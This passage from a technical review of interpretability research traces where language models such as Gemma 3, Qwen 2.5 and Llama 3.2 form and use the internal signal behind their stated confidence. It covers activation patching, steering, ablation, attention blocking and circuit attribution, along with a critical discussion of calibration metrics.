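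Large interventions can also change a model's output just by damaging its computation. Kumaran and colleagues report that the steered vectors stayed within the natural range, with cosine similarities to the originals above 0.99. But the stronger steering lowered the similarity to 0.992–0.994, while 95% of pairs of newline vectors from different questions have similarities above about 0.998. Equally large changes at the next token had no effect on the ratings, which is better evidence against general damage.

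### Corrupting the answer and restoring one vector

Successful steering shows that a position can influence the rating, but not that its normal activations contain enough information to support one. Activation patching tests this in four steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the residual stream at each layer and position.
2. Replace the starting vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other questions, so that the model no longer has the particular answer to evaluate.
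3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at one position and one layer put back the vector saved from the normal run.
4. Measure how much of the original rating returns.

The researchers did this with 200 answers that Gemma had rated highly, since low ratings have little room to fall. Corruption pushed the ratings down to the lowest class and changed the first token every time. They measured recovery as

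$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%,$$

where $M$ is the confidence rating or another measure of the output.

Restoring the newline's vector at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's vector recovered none (−1.4%). If corruption lowered a normal rating of 0.85 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would raise it to about 0.24.

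Recovery at the newline peaked at layer 25. Recovery at the colon rose sharply only after layer 30 and eventually became almost complete. This is expected in the last layers, because the model computes the rating directly from the colon's final vector, so the layer at which restoring the colon begins to work is more informative.

Recovery at the newline is only partial because later tokens still receive corrupted information from the answer's tokens and from any others that attended to them. The 24.3% figure therefore measures the effect of restoring one vector at one layer, not the newline's share of the normal computation.

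Patching also restores everything in the vector, which may include the identity of the answer. If the newline contained only the word "form", later layers could still compute a rating from it. To show that the newline holds something closer to confidence, the researchers needed to separate confidence from the answer's content.

### Ablating and swapping the stored signal

To test whether the confidence ratings depend on the signal at a position, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the vector there with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25 for the newline and after layer 30 for the colon. It had no effect at the token after the newline. They do not interpret the average as medium confidence, and compare it to averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which would not produce "mediocre".

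The swap experiment controlled for the content of the answer. The researchers copied the newline's vector from a donor question into a recipient question, leaving the recipient's text unchanged. Some swaps paired questions with similar ratings, and others paired a high rating with a low one. Any swap introduces information about an unrelated answer, so the swaps between similar ratings show how much disruption that causes by itself. The paired questions were also similar in length, as were their answers.

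Vectors from low-confidence donors lowered high ratings, and vectors from high-confidence donors raised low ones. Both shifts were larger than the disruption in the matched swaps. The effect was strongest at layer 26. Swaps at the colon worked at later layers, but swaps at the token after the newline did not.

The swaps show that the newline contains something that affects the rating and can be transferred between unrelated questions. Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that the newline does not merely encode features of the content that correlate with confidence, but their control is not strong enough to show this. The newline might record how well known the answer is, and later layers might turn that familiarity into a rating. High- and low-confidence donors would then differ in familiarity, so swapping their vectors would shift ratings in the same way.

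### Blocking attention between tokens

The remaining experiments traced how information reaches the newline and then the colon. An attention head at position $t$ adds up information from earlier positions,

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts} v_s,$$

where $v_s$ is the information available at position $s$ and $\alpha_{ts}$ is the weight the head gives it. Setting $\alpha_{ts}$ to zero in every head of a layer stops position $t$ from receiving anything directly from position $s$ in that layer.

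If Gemma computed its confidence on demand at the final colon, the colon would have to attend to the question and answer. Blocking those connections in all layers changed only about 10% of ratings, the same as blocking attention to a control token. But blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no effect either. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the newline and the colon, and information could pass through any of them.

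The researchers therefore wrote a much shorter prompt that asks for a single digit from 0 to 9. They blocked attention in 12 neighbouring layers at a time, on 500 questions:

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon to question and answer | About 10% | No clear peak |
| Colon to the token after the newline (control) | About 10% | No clear peak |
| Colon to newline | About 21% | 30–36 |
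| Newline to answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

Information moves from the answer to the newline first, then from the newline to the colon several layers later, an order that fits cached retrieval. However, blocking the connection between the newline and the colon changed the rating in only about 11 percentage points more cases than the control did, and most ratings stayed the same. The layer ranges are also approximate, because each test covered 12 layers.

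The long prompt can be used to estimate how much information passes through the newline. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer's last token changed 50% of ratings. Letting only the newline attend to it reduced this to 20%. Blocking attention to all the answer's tokens changed 70% of ratings, or 40% when the newline alone could still attend to them.

So the newline carries much of the information, but some reaches the rating by other routes, including through instruction tokens where the model has already processed the request for a rating. Part of the evaluation could still happen on demand at those tokens, although the experiments rule out an important role for direct attention from the final colon to the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway but not the only one.

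### How deep the signal forms

The five interventions agree well on depth:

| Experiment | Newline after the answer | Final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Patching | 25 | Rises after 30 |
| Ablation | 25 | Rises after 30 |
| Swaps | 26 | Later than at the newline |
| Attention blocking | Collects from the answer at 22–28 | Collects from the newline at 30–36 |

Across all five, the most effective layers are at relative depths of about 0.35 to 0.45 for the newline and about 0.5 to 0.6 for the colon. Both ranges are well below the 0.75 to 0.84 at which Miao and Ungar's steering worked best, and the newline's range is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' emphasis on middle and late layers.

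The peak at layer 25 marks a depth by which the confidence signal has formed, not necessarily the layer that computes it. Some of the computation may happen earlier, at the answer's own tokens. Restoring the newline's vector can work only after the signal has reached the newline and before it has passed to later tokens. At layer 10 the saved vector would contain too little of the signal, and at layer 45 restoring it would probably come too late to affect the colon. Zahedi and colleagues' country swaps likewise worked only up to a certain depth.

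The layers above 35 turn the signal at the colon into a choice of words. Entropy neurons in the last layer could also spread probability over more of the ten classes. Kumaran and colleagues tested every layer from 20 to 35 but only six others, so they could have missed a narrow effect outside that range.

### What the signal adds to token probabilities

The signal at the newline could simply summarize how probable the answer's tokens were when the model generated them. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues predicted the ratings of 3,000 answers with three ridge regressions: one on the newline's activations, one on token probabilities, and one on both. The activations' unique contribution is the gain in R-squared from adding them to the token probabilities:

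$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = \max(0,\; R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}).$$

The six measures of token probability were largely redundant. The lowest log-probability of any token in the answer predicted the ratings as well alone as all six measures did together, while the average gave an R-squared of 0.084 and the highest gave 0.025. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 to all six measures raised R-squared from 0.10 to 0.48.

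That gain may reflect the difficulty of the question or the familiarity of its subject rather than an evaluation of the answer. The best layer for this probe also came well after the layers where changing the newline had the most effect. By layer 40, the signal was easy to read from the newline, but most of the information used at the colon had already reached it.

The researchers also steered, patched and ablated activations at the last token before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first word. These interventions did not affect the later confidence rating. If stated confidence were a direct report of the signals that produced the answer, they should have changed it. Activations at this position did predict some of the variation in ratings, with an R-squared of about 0.2, but that information apparently had little effect on the rating Gemma gave.

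### Other prompts and models

Changing the newline also affected ratings when Gemma used a scale from 0 to 100, and when the questions came from BigMath, a set of maths problems, or from MMLU. The swap results on MMLU were weaker, and some were not significant, perhaps because Gemma gave high ratings to most of its answers.

The main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. Effects at the newline again appeared in earlier layers than effects at the colon, though steering was weaker than in Gemma. Qwen used the extreme ratings too rarely to supply enough examples, so the researchers contrasted "Likely" with "Unlikely" instead. That narrower contrast could explain the weaker steering.

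Magistral Small is a 40-layer model from Mistral AI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the question, the reasoning and the answer, then restored the activations at the newline after the answer. This recovered much of the model's confidence, while restoring the next token had no effect. Swapping activations at the newline also changed the ratings, mainly by raising low ones. Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so high ratings were hard to change.

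However, ablating the newline affected Magistral's ratings no more than ablating the next token did. Probes showed that information about the coming rating built up over the reasoning, and that the last token before the answer contained about as much of it as the newline did. If the colon can collect the same signal from the reasoning, removing one copy would make little difference, which may explain the ablation result. In this model, the newline's vector can support a high rating but isn't necessary for one.

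Kumaran and colleagues kept the wording of each prompt fixed in all these experiments. Paraphrasing the prompt or telling the model to respond cautiously could change the signal at the newline, or only how the model converts that signal into a rating at the colon. The rating may also depend on whose answer the prompt says it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that six open models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. The prompts for Gemma described the answer as the model's own, so these experiments cannot show at which position or layer such a difference would arise.

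### The same positions in error detection

If the newline stores an evaluation of the answer, Gemma should be able to use it for more than confidence ratings. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested this by showing Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asking whether each was correct. Gemma called 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. A linear probe on the newline at layer 30 predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.986, even though the request for a verdict came after the newline. Stated confidence, token probability and actual correctness combined predicted them with an AUROC of 0.908.

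The patching experiments used d′, a measure of how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones, where zero means not at all. Corrupting the answer reduced Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. The researchers then restored one vector at a time, and repeated the experiment in Qwen 2.5 7B. Relative depths are in brackets:

| Restored position | Best layer in Gemma | Recovery in Gemma | Best layer in Qwen | Recovery in Qwen |
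|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 15 (0.24) | About 100% | 10 (0.36) | 59% |
| Newline | 30 (0.48) | 74% | 15 (0.54) | 70% |
| Last prompt token | 35 (0.56) | 107% | 19 (0.68) | 103% |

The signal moves through the same three positions in the same order in both models, but somewhat later in Qwen relative to its number of layers. In this experiment, the newline's best layer in Gemma was 30, compared with 25 for confidence ratings. The best layer can therefore depend on which output the researchers measure, even for the same model and token position.

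Ablating the newline alone did not affect error detection in either model, whereas ablating the last answer token badly damaged it until about the middle layers. Ablating both positions together tested whether the newline held a spare copy of the signal. At layer 27 of Gemma, d′ was 0.82 with only the last answer token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated. At layer 15 of Qwen, the values were 0.93 and 0.45. The newline therefore contributes to error detection, but error detection does not need it while the answer token is intact.

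This redundancy makes a null result harder to interpret. A researcher who ablated only the newline would have concluded that it plays no part in error detection, while one who used only patching might have thought it was the main source of the signal.

The newline also contained some information about whether Gemma could fix its mistakes. Among 856 wrong answers that the model later changed, the probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. The model's observable outputs, including its stated confidence, predicted this no better than chance. The probe's score is modest, but it suggests that the stored signal includes more than a general level of confidence.

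### Abstaining and standing by an answer

Confidence should also affect whether a model answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. To build a steering direction, they took questions the model had answered correctly and contrasted those where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with those where the two were close in probability. They then added or subtracted this direction at the last token of the prompt.

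Steering was most effective at layer 31, a relative depth of 0.50. Averaged over layers 30–40, the abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Without steering it was 28.2%. Moving from the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence extreme also reduced the accuracy of the answers the model gave, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

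The effect is large, but it is fairly indirect evidence about confidence. The direction comes from the difference in probability between answering and abstaining, so we would expect it to change how often the model abstains. A further analysis attributes 67.1% of the effect to probability shifting from abstaining to the real answers. This is also unsurprising, since the model abstains whenever abstaining is its most probable option.

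Confidence measurements taken before the models had the option to abstain avoid this problem, because they did not depend on the probability of abstaining. In Gemma and three other models, next-token confidence and stated confidence each helped predict later abstention, even after controlling for the other. These results are correlational.

Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes at the last token before the answer in these multiple-choice prompts. At layer 37, the probes predicted stated confidence with an R-squared of 0.39 and next-token confidence with 0.58. In the trivia experiments, probes at the same position had predicted stated confidence less well, and the position had no causal effect on it. The difference may arise because the model has already read the candidate answers by that point in a multiple-choice question.

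At the last position before the output, interventions were most effective at layers 30–35 for confidence ratings, layer 35 for error detection and layer 31 for abstention. These depths may be similar because Gemma 3 27B moves information of any kind to that position at around these layers. The studies did not run the same interventions on an unrelated kind of output, so they cannot show that these depths are specific to confidence.

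It is also unclear whether the stored signal should be called "confidence". Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide separately whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that do not write out their reasoning, class ratings of confidence predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. The median difference for calibrated token probabilities was 0.02.

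This pattern could arise even if the ratings were noisy estimates of correctness. If a model withheld every answer rated below some threshold, its ratings would predict its decisions better than they predicted whether its answers were correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decision, but was close to chance at predicting correctness.

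The newline's activations in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 similarly predicted the model's later decision before it received the prompt for that decision. They reflected the decision more than whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed the decisions. The signal at the newline may therefore represent the model's readiness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct.

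## The late-layer circuit behind inflated stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues traced confidence through Gemma 3 from the answer to the rating. Zhao and colleagues started with high ratings that models gave to wrong answers and looked for the components that had raised those ratings. Their work is the most direct evidence that middle and late layers write confidence. It shows that late layers convert a signal into a high number, but it is much weaker evidence about where that signal comes from, because the main tests changed activations only at the last token of the prompt.

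### Two prompts that differ only in the answer

The study covers two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B with 36 layers and Llama-3.2-3B with 28, on factual questions from PopQA, NQ-Open and MMLU. Each model answered a question and, in a second step, rated its confidence in the answer with a whole number from 0 to 99. The ratings were badly inflated. On PopQA, Qwen's confidence averaged 66, although it got only about 17% of the questions right.

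To find out what inflates a rating, the researchers needed a comparison run with a nearly identical prompt but a lower rating. They replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the true answer and left all other tokens unchanged. Oddly, this often made the rating fall sharply, and Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit only in these cases. They excluded questions where the true answer raised the rating, because opposite effects would cancel in an average, and questions where it made little difference.

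### Turning a rating into one measurable quantity

A rating is a choice among a hundred numbers, so no single token's logit measures it. The researchers therefore compared a set of high numbers, $H = \{70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99\}$, with a set of low ones, $L = \{0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30\}$. Their target-set logit difference, or TSLD, is

$$\text{TSLD} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} \text{logit}(c_1) \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} \text{logit}(c_1),$$

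where $c_1$ is the first token of the number $c$. The logits come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating. Subtracting the low set cancels any change that moves all the logits together.

Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so 80 and 85 both begin with the token "8". Suppose the logits for the first digit are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Answer in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
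|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's wrong answer | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| True answer | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

With the wrong answer, the high set averages 14 and the low set, which includes the digits 1 and 2 twice, averages 5, so the TSLD is 9. With the true answer, the averages are 10 and 8, so the TSLD falls by 7 to 2. The most likely first digit is "8" in both runs.

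TSLD can therefore change without the written rating changing, but changes in the two were fairly closely correlated, at 0.815 in Qwen and 0.734 in Llama. Changes in TSLD thus account for about 66% and 54% of the variation in rating changes. The choice of numbers in the two sets also matters little. Using any of four alternative pairs of sets changed at most one of the ten highest-ranked components for Qwen on PopQA.

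### Edge attribution with integrated gradients

The next step treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one contributes to the input of the other through the residual stream. Qwen's graph has 527,743 possible edges and Llama's has 693,267. Patching every edge separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs per question, so the researchers used gradients to estimate all the effects together:

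1. Run the prompt with the wrong answer (the "clean" run) and the prompt with the true answer (the "corrupted" run), and save every component's output.
2. For each component $a$, subtract its corrupted output from its clean output. The difference is what $a$ contributes differently when the model rates its own wrong answer.
3. For each later component $b$, compute the gradient of the TSLD with respect to $b$'s input. This gives the change in TSLD that a small change in the input would cause.
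4. Multiply the two, to estimate how much of the difference in TSLD passes along the edge from $a$ to $b$.

A gradient at a single point can mislead. If a component is already saturated in the clean run, a small change in its input has no effect, so its gradient is near zero even when the component is essential. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over $m$ points $x_k$ between the two runs, here five:

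$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial\,\text{TSLD}}{\partial\,\text{input}_b}\bigg|_{x_k}\right) \cdot \bigl(\text{out}_a^{\text{clean}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{corrupt}}\bigr).$$

If $a$'s output differs by 2 units along one direction, and the gradients along it at the five points are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the average gradient is 0.38 and the edge scores 2 × 0.38 = 0.76. With only the last gradient, the score would be zero.

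Zhao and colleagues then summed the scores of all the edges attached to each component and averaged the totals over questions. They call the highest-scoring part of the graph the Confidence Mover Circuit.

### The components and the tests of their effect

In Qwen2.5-3B, nearly all the top components were MLPs in layers 24–35, with an occasional attention head from layers 24 and 27. Eight of the top ten were the same on all three datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top components included two attention heads in layers 13 and 14, MLPs in layers 14, 23, 25 and 27, and several MLPs from layers 0–4. Seven of the top ten were the same on all three datasets.

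Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervening. Keeping only the 2,000–3,000 highest-scoring edges, well under 1% of the total, reproduced 70% of the effect on the TSLD, and adding more edges brought this above 85%. The circuit is thus nearly sufficient. To test whether it is also necessary, they removed the top 3,000 edges and kept the rest:

| Model | Dataset | TSLD of the full model | Reduction after removal | Share removed |
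|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 10.05 | 7.92 | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQ-Open | 9.68 | 7.25 | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 4.79 | 3.56 | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQ-Open | 4.55 | 3.37 | 74.1% |

These are strong results for such a small part of the graph. But the 3,000 edges can come from any layer, so the test shows that the circuit is sparse without showing that it is in the later layers.

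The evidence about depth comes from ablating single components, which meant replacing a component's output at the last prompt token with its output from the corrupted run. In Qwen, the MLP in layer 30 (relative depth 0.83) had the largest effect, followed by those in layers 35 (0.97) and 26 (0.72). In Llama, a head in layer 14 (0.50) had the largest effect, followed by the MLP in layer 27 (0.96) and a head in layer 13 (0.46). Llama's early MLPs had no effect when ablated individually, despite their high attribution scores.

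Ablating all ten top components in Qwen reduced the TSLD on PopQA by 8.5, although the ten separate reductions add up to about 20.3. This would happen if the components work partly in series. Ablating the MLP in layer 26 also changes the input to layers 30 and 35, so adding up the single ablations counts the same signal several times. (Self-repair, in which later layers make up for a missing part, would have the opposite effect.)

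The joint reduction also matches the 8.50 average fall in TSLD when the true answer replaced the wrong one in the same model and dataset. Nearly all the difference between the two runs therefore passes through these components at the last token. If earlier layers had written this difference directly into the digits' logits, most of it would have remained after the ablation. This is good evidence that Qwen's late MLPs convert the signal into a preference for high numbers.

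The attribution result also held in a larger model. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, nine of the top ten components on PopQA were MLPs in layers 18–27, and nine of the ten recurred on NQ-Open. Those layers span relative depths of 0.64 to 0.96, almost the same range as in the 3B model.

### Work that an ablation at the last token cannot detect

The ablation cannot establish Zhao and colleagues' interpretation that Llama's early MLPs pass information along without driving the overconfidence themselves. The last prompt token is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, and in the lowest layers its residual stream has received little from the answer. The early MLPs' outputs at that token must therefore be almost identical in both runs, so swapping them would have no effect, whatever those MLPs do at other tokens.

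At the answer's tokens, by contrast, the two runs differ from the start. The early MLPs probably score highly because of what they do there, such as combining the tokens into a name the model can recognize. Testing this would require ablating those MLPs at the answer's tokens.

The same limit applies to every layer below the depth where information about the answer reaches the last token. In Gemma 3, that happened about halfway up the stack. Llama's two important heads are at a similar depth, so they may fetch a signal that earlier layers already computed at the answer or just after it. The component tests by Zhao and colleagues support a claim about what middle-to-late layers do at the position where the model writes the rating, which is narrower than their conclusion that those layers drive inflated confidence.

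The researchers have some evidence that searching with the TSLD does not inherently favour layers close to the output, even though the TSLD is computed from the logits. They ran the same attribution method on the same questions with the logit of the factual answer in place of the TSLD. The resulting circuit extended further through the early and middle layers, so the method can find earlier components when they matter to the measured output.

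The late MLPs seem to do something more specific than write numbers. For the set-aside questions where the true answer raised the rating, attribution found mainly attention heads, in layers 26, 28 and 35, along with MLPs in layers 13 and 19. None of the top ten components was on the original list, even though the output was again a number.

However, the mismatch also makes it harder to call layers 24–35 "the confidence layers". A component that sets the level of confidence should matter both when confidence rises and when it falls. The mismatch may come from the ranking method. Components that work in reverse get negative scores, so if the researchers ranked components by signed score, a shared component could be first on one list and last on the other.

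### Whether the corrected ratings contain information

The researchers also used the circuit to reduce overconfidence. In mean ablation, they replaced the outputs of the top ten components at the last token with averages from the corrupted runs. In steering, they subtracted an average overconfidence direction scaled by a strength $\alpha$. Both interventions affected only the rating, so the answers and their accuracy stayed the same.

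The most striking result is for Llama on PopQA, where mean ablation reduced ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. But a model that always states its overall accuracy, or base rate, also has a low ECE. The Brier score helps to detect this. If a model is right with probability $p$ and always states $p$, its Brier score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Llama's ratings on PopQA averaged 77 out of 100. With an ECE of 57 points, this puts its accuracy at about 20%, assuming that it was overconfident throughout the range. Always stating 20% would give a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160. The actual scores were:

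| Ratings | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, α = 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Steering, α = 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, α = 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Always stating 20% | 0 | 0.160 |

After mean ablation, Llama's ratings were no more useful by this measure than a constant rating of 20%. The drop to 0.018 therefore seems to come almost entirely from the ratings matching the base rate. AUROC would show whether this is right, since a constant rating scores exactly 0.5.

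Steering at α = 0.5 gave a lower Brier score than either mean ablation or a constant rating, although its ECE was more than three times as high as mean ablation's. The Brier comparison with mean ablation does not depend on the estimate of Llama's accuracy, because both settings rate the same answers. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 improved ECE by removing information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

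Qwen's results are similar, but with smaller margins. Its best Brier scores after steering were 0.130 on PopQA and 0.159 on NQ-Open, compared with about 0.140 and 0.165 for a constant rating. On MMLU its best score was 0.263, worse than the 0.234 it would get by always stating its accuracy of roughly 62%.

Some of the remaining information may have been in the original ratings. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from ratings to observed accuracy, reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA without changing the model's activations. In all four model-dataset combinations that Zhao and colleagues compared, at least one standard method of this kind had a lower ECE than their best intervention. They present their interventions as a complement to such methods and do not claim the best calibration.

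The interventions confirm that the components influence the rating, but they are weaker evidence that the circuit causes the miscalibration. When a model is wrong about 80% of the time and highly confident, almost anything that lowers its ratings will improve ECE. Steering ten randomly chosen late components by the same amount would be an informative control.

The amount of inflation also depends heavily on the test. Zhao and colleagues report an ECE of 0.647 for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA. Kumaran and colleagues, using ten verbal classes, found an ECE of only 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, with a modest AUROC of 0.65. The cause of the gap is uncertain because both the questions and the rating format differ. A model that gives similar ratings regardless of difficulty will look well calibrated on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones, with no change in its circuits.

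### Confidence in an answer and confidence in the truth

Replacing a wrong answer with the true one changes more than its correctness. It also changes the words, the meaning and often the length. To find out which change lowers the rating, the researchers repeated the search in Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA with four kinds of replacement. In their example, the question asks for Henry Feilden's occupation and the model has answered "architect". The changes in TSLD are averages over many questions:

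| Replacement | Example | Change in TSLD | Top-ten components in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another wording of the true answer | Political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 | 7 |

All four lowered the TSLD by about the same amount, so the circuit does not detect truth. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident "in what it said, not in what is true".

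The experiment establishes that Qwen often rates its own wrong answer with more confidence than the true one, but not that correctness has little effect on its ratings in general. Before the test began, the search excluded every question where the true answer had raised Qwen's confidence and kept only those where it had lowered it. A signal will look insensitive to correctness on the remaining questions partly because of this selection.

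It is also unclear why every replacement lowers the rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes a bias towards a model's own answers that depends on whose turn contains the answer. Here the replacement stayed in the model's own turn, so the cause must involve the content. Perhaps the circuit responds to how likely the model would have been to give that answer. Qwen chose the original answer itself, and all four replacements would usually be less likely.

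This explanation may still hold even though token probabilities predicted Gemma's ratings poorly, because that result covers only answers Gemma wrote itself. Answers from other sources can be far less probable, so probability could matter more in the replacement experiment.

If the circuit assessed how well an answer fits the question, "board game" should lower confidence much more than "priest", but the difference was only about one point of TSLD. Either this small model assesses fit very coarsely, or the replacements had already pushed the measure close to its minimum.

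### Circuits shared by uncertainty and factual recall

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, judge their knowledge using the same components that retrieve it. They measured uncertainty with a probe that estimated how likely the model was to answer correctly. To train the probe, they sampled 32 answers to each question and had it predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's activations at the end of the question. The probe therefore measures what this report calls a correctness signal, taken before the answer, rather than stated confidence.

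They used the same corrupt-and-restore method as Kumaran and colleagues, but corrupted the subject of the question, such as "Google Street View", instead of the answer. After each restoration, they recorded the model's probability of the right first token, $m$, and the probe's estimate, $p$. If the two depend on the same parts of the network, each restoration should bring both back by the same proportion:

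$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

In most cases, this rule accounted for more than 60% of the variation in $m$. The important locations formed two groups, one in early layers at the subject's tokens and one in later layers at the last token. The match was not exact, since the answer and the uncertainty information often moved to the last token in different layers, and restoring a state usually affected the probe more than the model.

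Teplica and colleagues also set the outputs of whole attention or MLP components to zero. When removing a component reduced accuracy, it tended to change the probe's estimate too. This relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though the median R-squared was only 0.33. In another test, they removed random groups of components and used regression to estimate each component's effect. The effects on accuracy and on the probe were correlated beyond chance in all but one case.

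The phrase "shared circuits" makes these results sound more surprising than they are. The probe reads the same vector that the model uses to produce the first token of its answer, so an intervention that removes the question's subject from that vector will harm both the answer and any estimate based on the vector. Comparing whole layers and positions also cannot show whether the same heads or neurons contribute to both. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that the correctness signal comes from an entirely separate part of the network.

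Zhao and colleagues found much less overlap for stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top-ten lists for their confidence circuit and the factual-answer circuit shared three of seventeen distinct components, a Jaccard overlap of 0.18. They suggest that Qwen's computation of the answer contains real uncertainty that the circuit for the rating doesn't pass on.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things, and Miao and Ungar likewise found little overlap between accuracy and stated confidence with their probes. However, the comparison in Qwen used only questions that the model had answered wrongly, so the "factual" circuit comes from cases where recall failed. Questions that the model answered correctly would better show which components retrieve facts.

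### How the late circuit could use a stored signal

Zhao et al. and Kumaran et al. appear to disagree about both the depth and the meaning of the confidence signal. The disagreement about depth is easier to resolve because the two groups intervened at different token positions. A model could evaluate an answer in its middle layers, store the result at the newline after the answer, and copy it to the end of the prompt, where late MLPs turn it into a number.

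Results from Qwen2.5-7B fit this sequence. In the error-detection experiment, restoring the last prompt token worked best at layer 19. The MLPs that Zhao and colleagues found in this model are in layers 18–27, so they begin at about the depth where the signal reaches that token. The match is suggestive, but the earlier experiment measured right-or-wrong verdicts, not confidence ratings.

The disagreement about what the signal means is harder to resolve. One study describes a signal that is largely insensitive to correctness, while the other describes an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Both could be right if, as Kumaran's experiments suggest, the signal mainly reflects how likely the model is to keep its answer.

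In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran's probes just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the last token of the question, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about whether to abstain therefore appeared only after the model had answered.

Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is expected, because the model computes its later decision from its own activations, whereas correctness also depends on facts it may not know. But the probe for the decision also outperformed a combination of stated confidence and token probability by about 0.12 AUROC, so the state after the answer contains information about the model's commitment that neither measure fully captures. If Qwen has a similar state, replacing its answer with one it would not stand by should lower the rating, whether or not the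 replacement is true.

Alternatively, the late layers might distort an informative evaluation. Suppose the stored signal distinguishes good answers from bad ones, but the late MLPs add a large constant to every rating. The ratings would be much too high but would still rank answers reasonably well. Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that the circuit may impose a high default. Under this explanation, a moderate intervention on the late MLPs would lower the average rating and leave AUROC almost unchanged. If AUROC fell to chance instead, the MLPs would be carrying the evaluation itself.

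Llama's Brier scores after mean ablation point towards the second outcome, but replacing ten components near the output could destroy almost any signal. A better test would use Qwen2.5-7B, which both groups have studied. Researchers could replace the answer, restore only the newline's original vector and measure whether the late MLPs' outputs return to normal. If the outputs did, the late circuit would be reading the stored signal. To test what the signal represents, researchers should include true and false replacement answers to which the model assigns equal probability, and choose questions without regard to how the rating responds.

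## Other output signals: traits, truthfulness, output language and reports of internal states

In Gemma 3, the signal behind a confidence rating forms before the middle of the network, and in Qwen, late MLPs help turn such a signal into a high number. Work on other high-level properties of model output suggests that this pattern is fairly typical, although several cases don't fit.

### Features that represent a concept and features that promote a word

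*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the clearest account of how a model gets from a concept to a word. The researchers used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many match a recognizable concept. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output.

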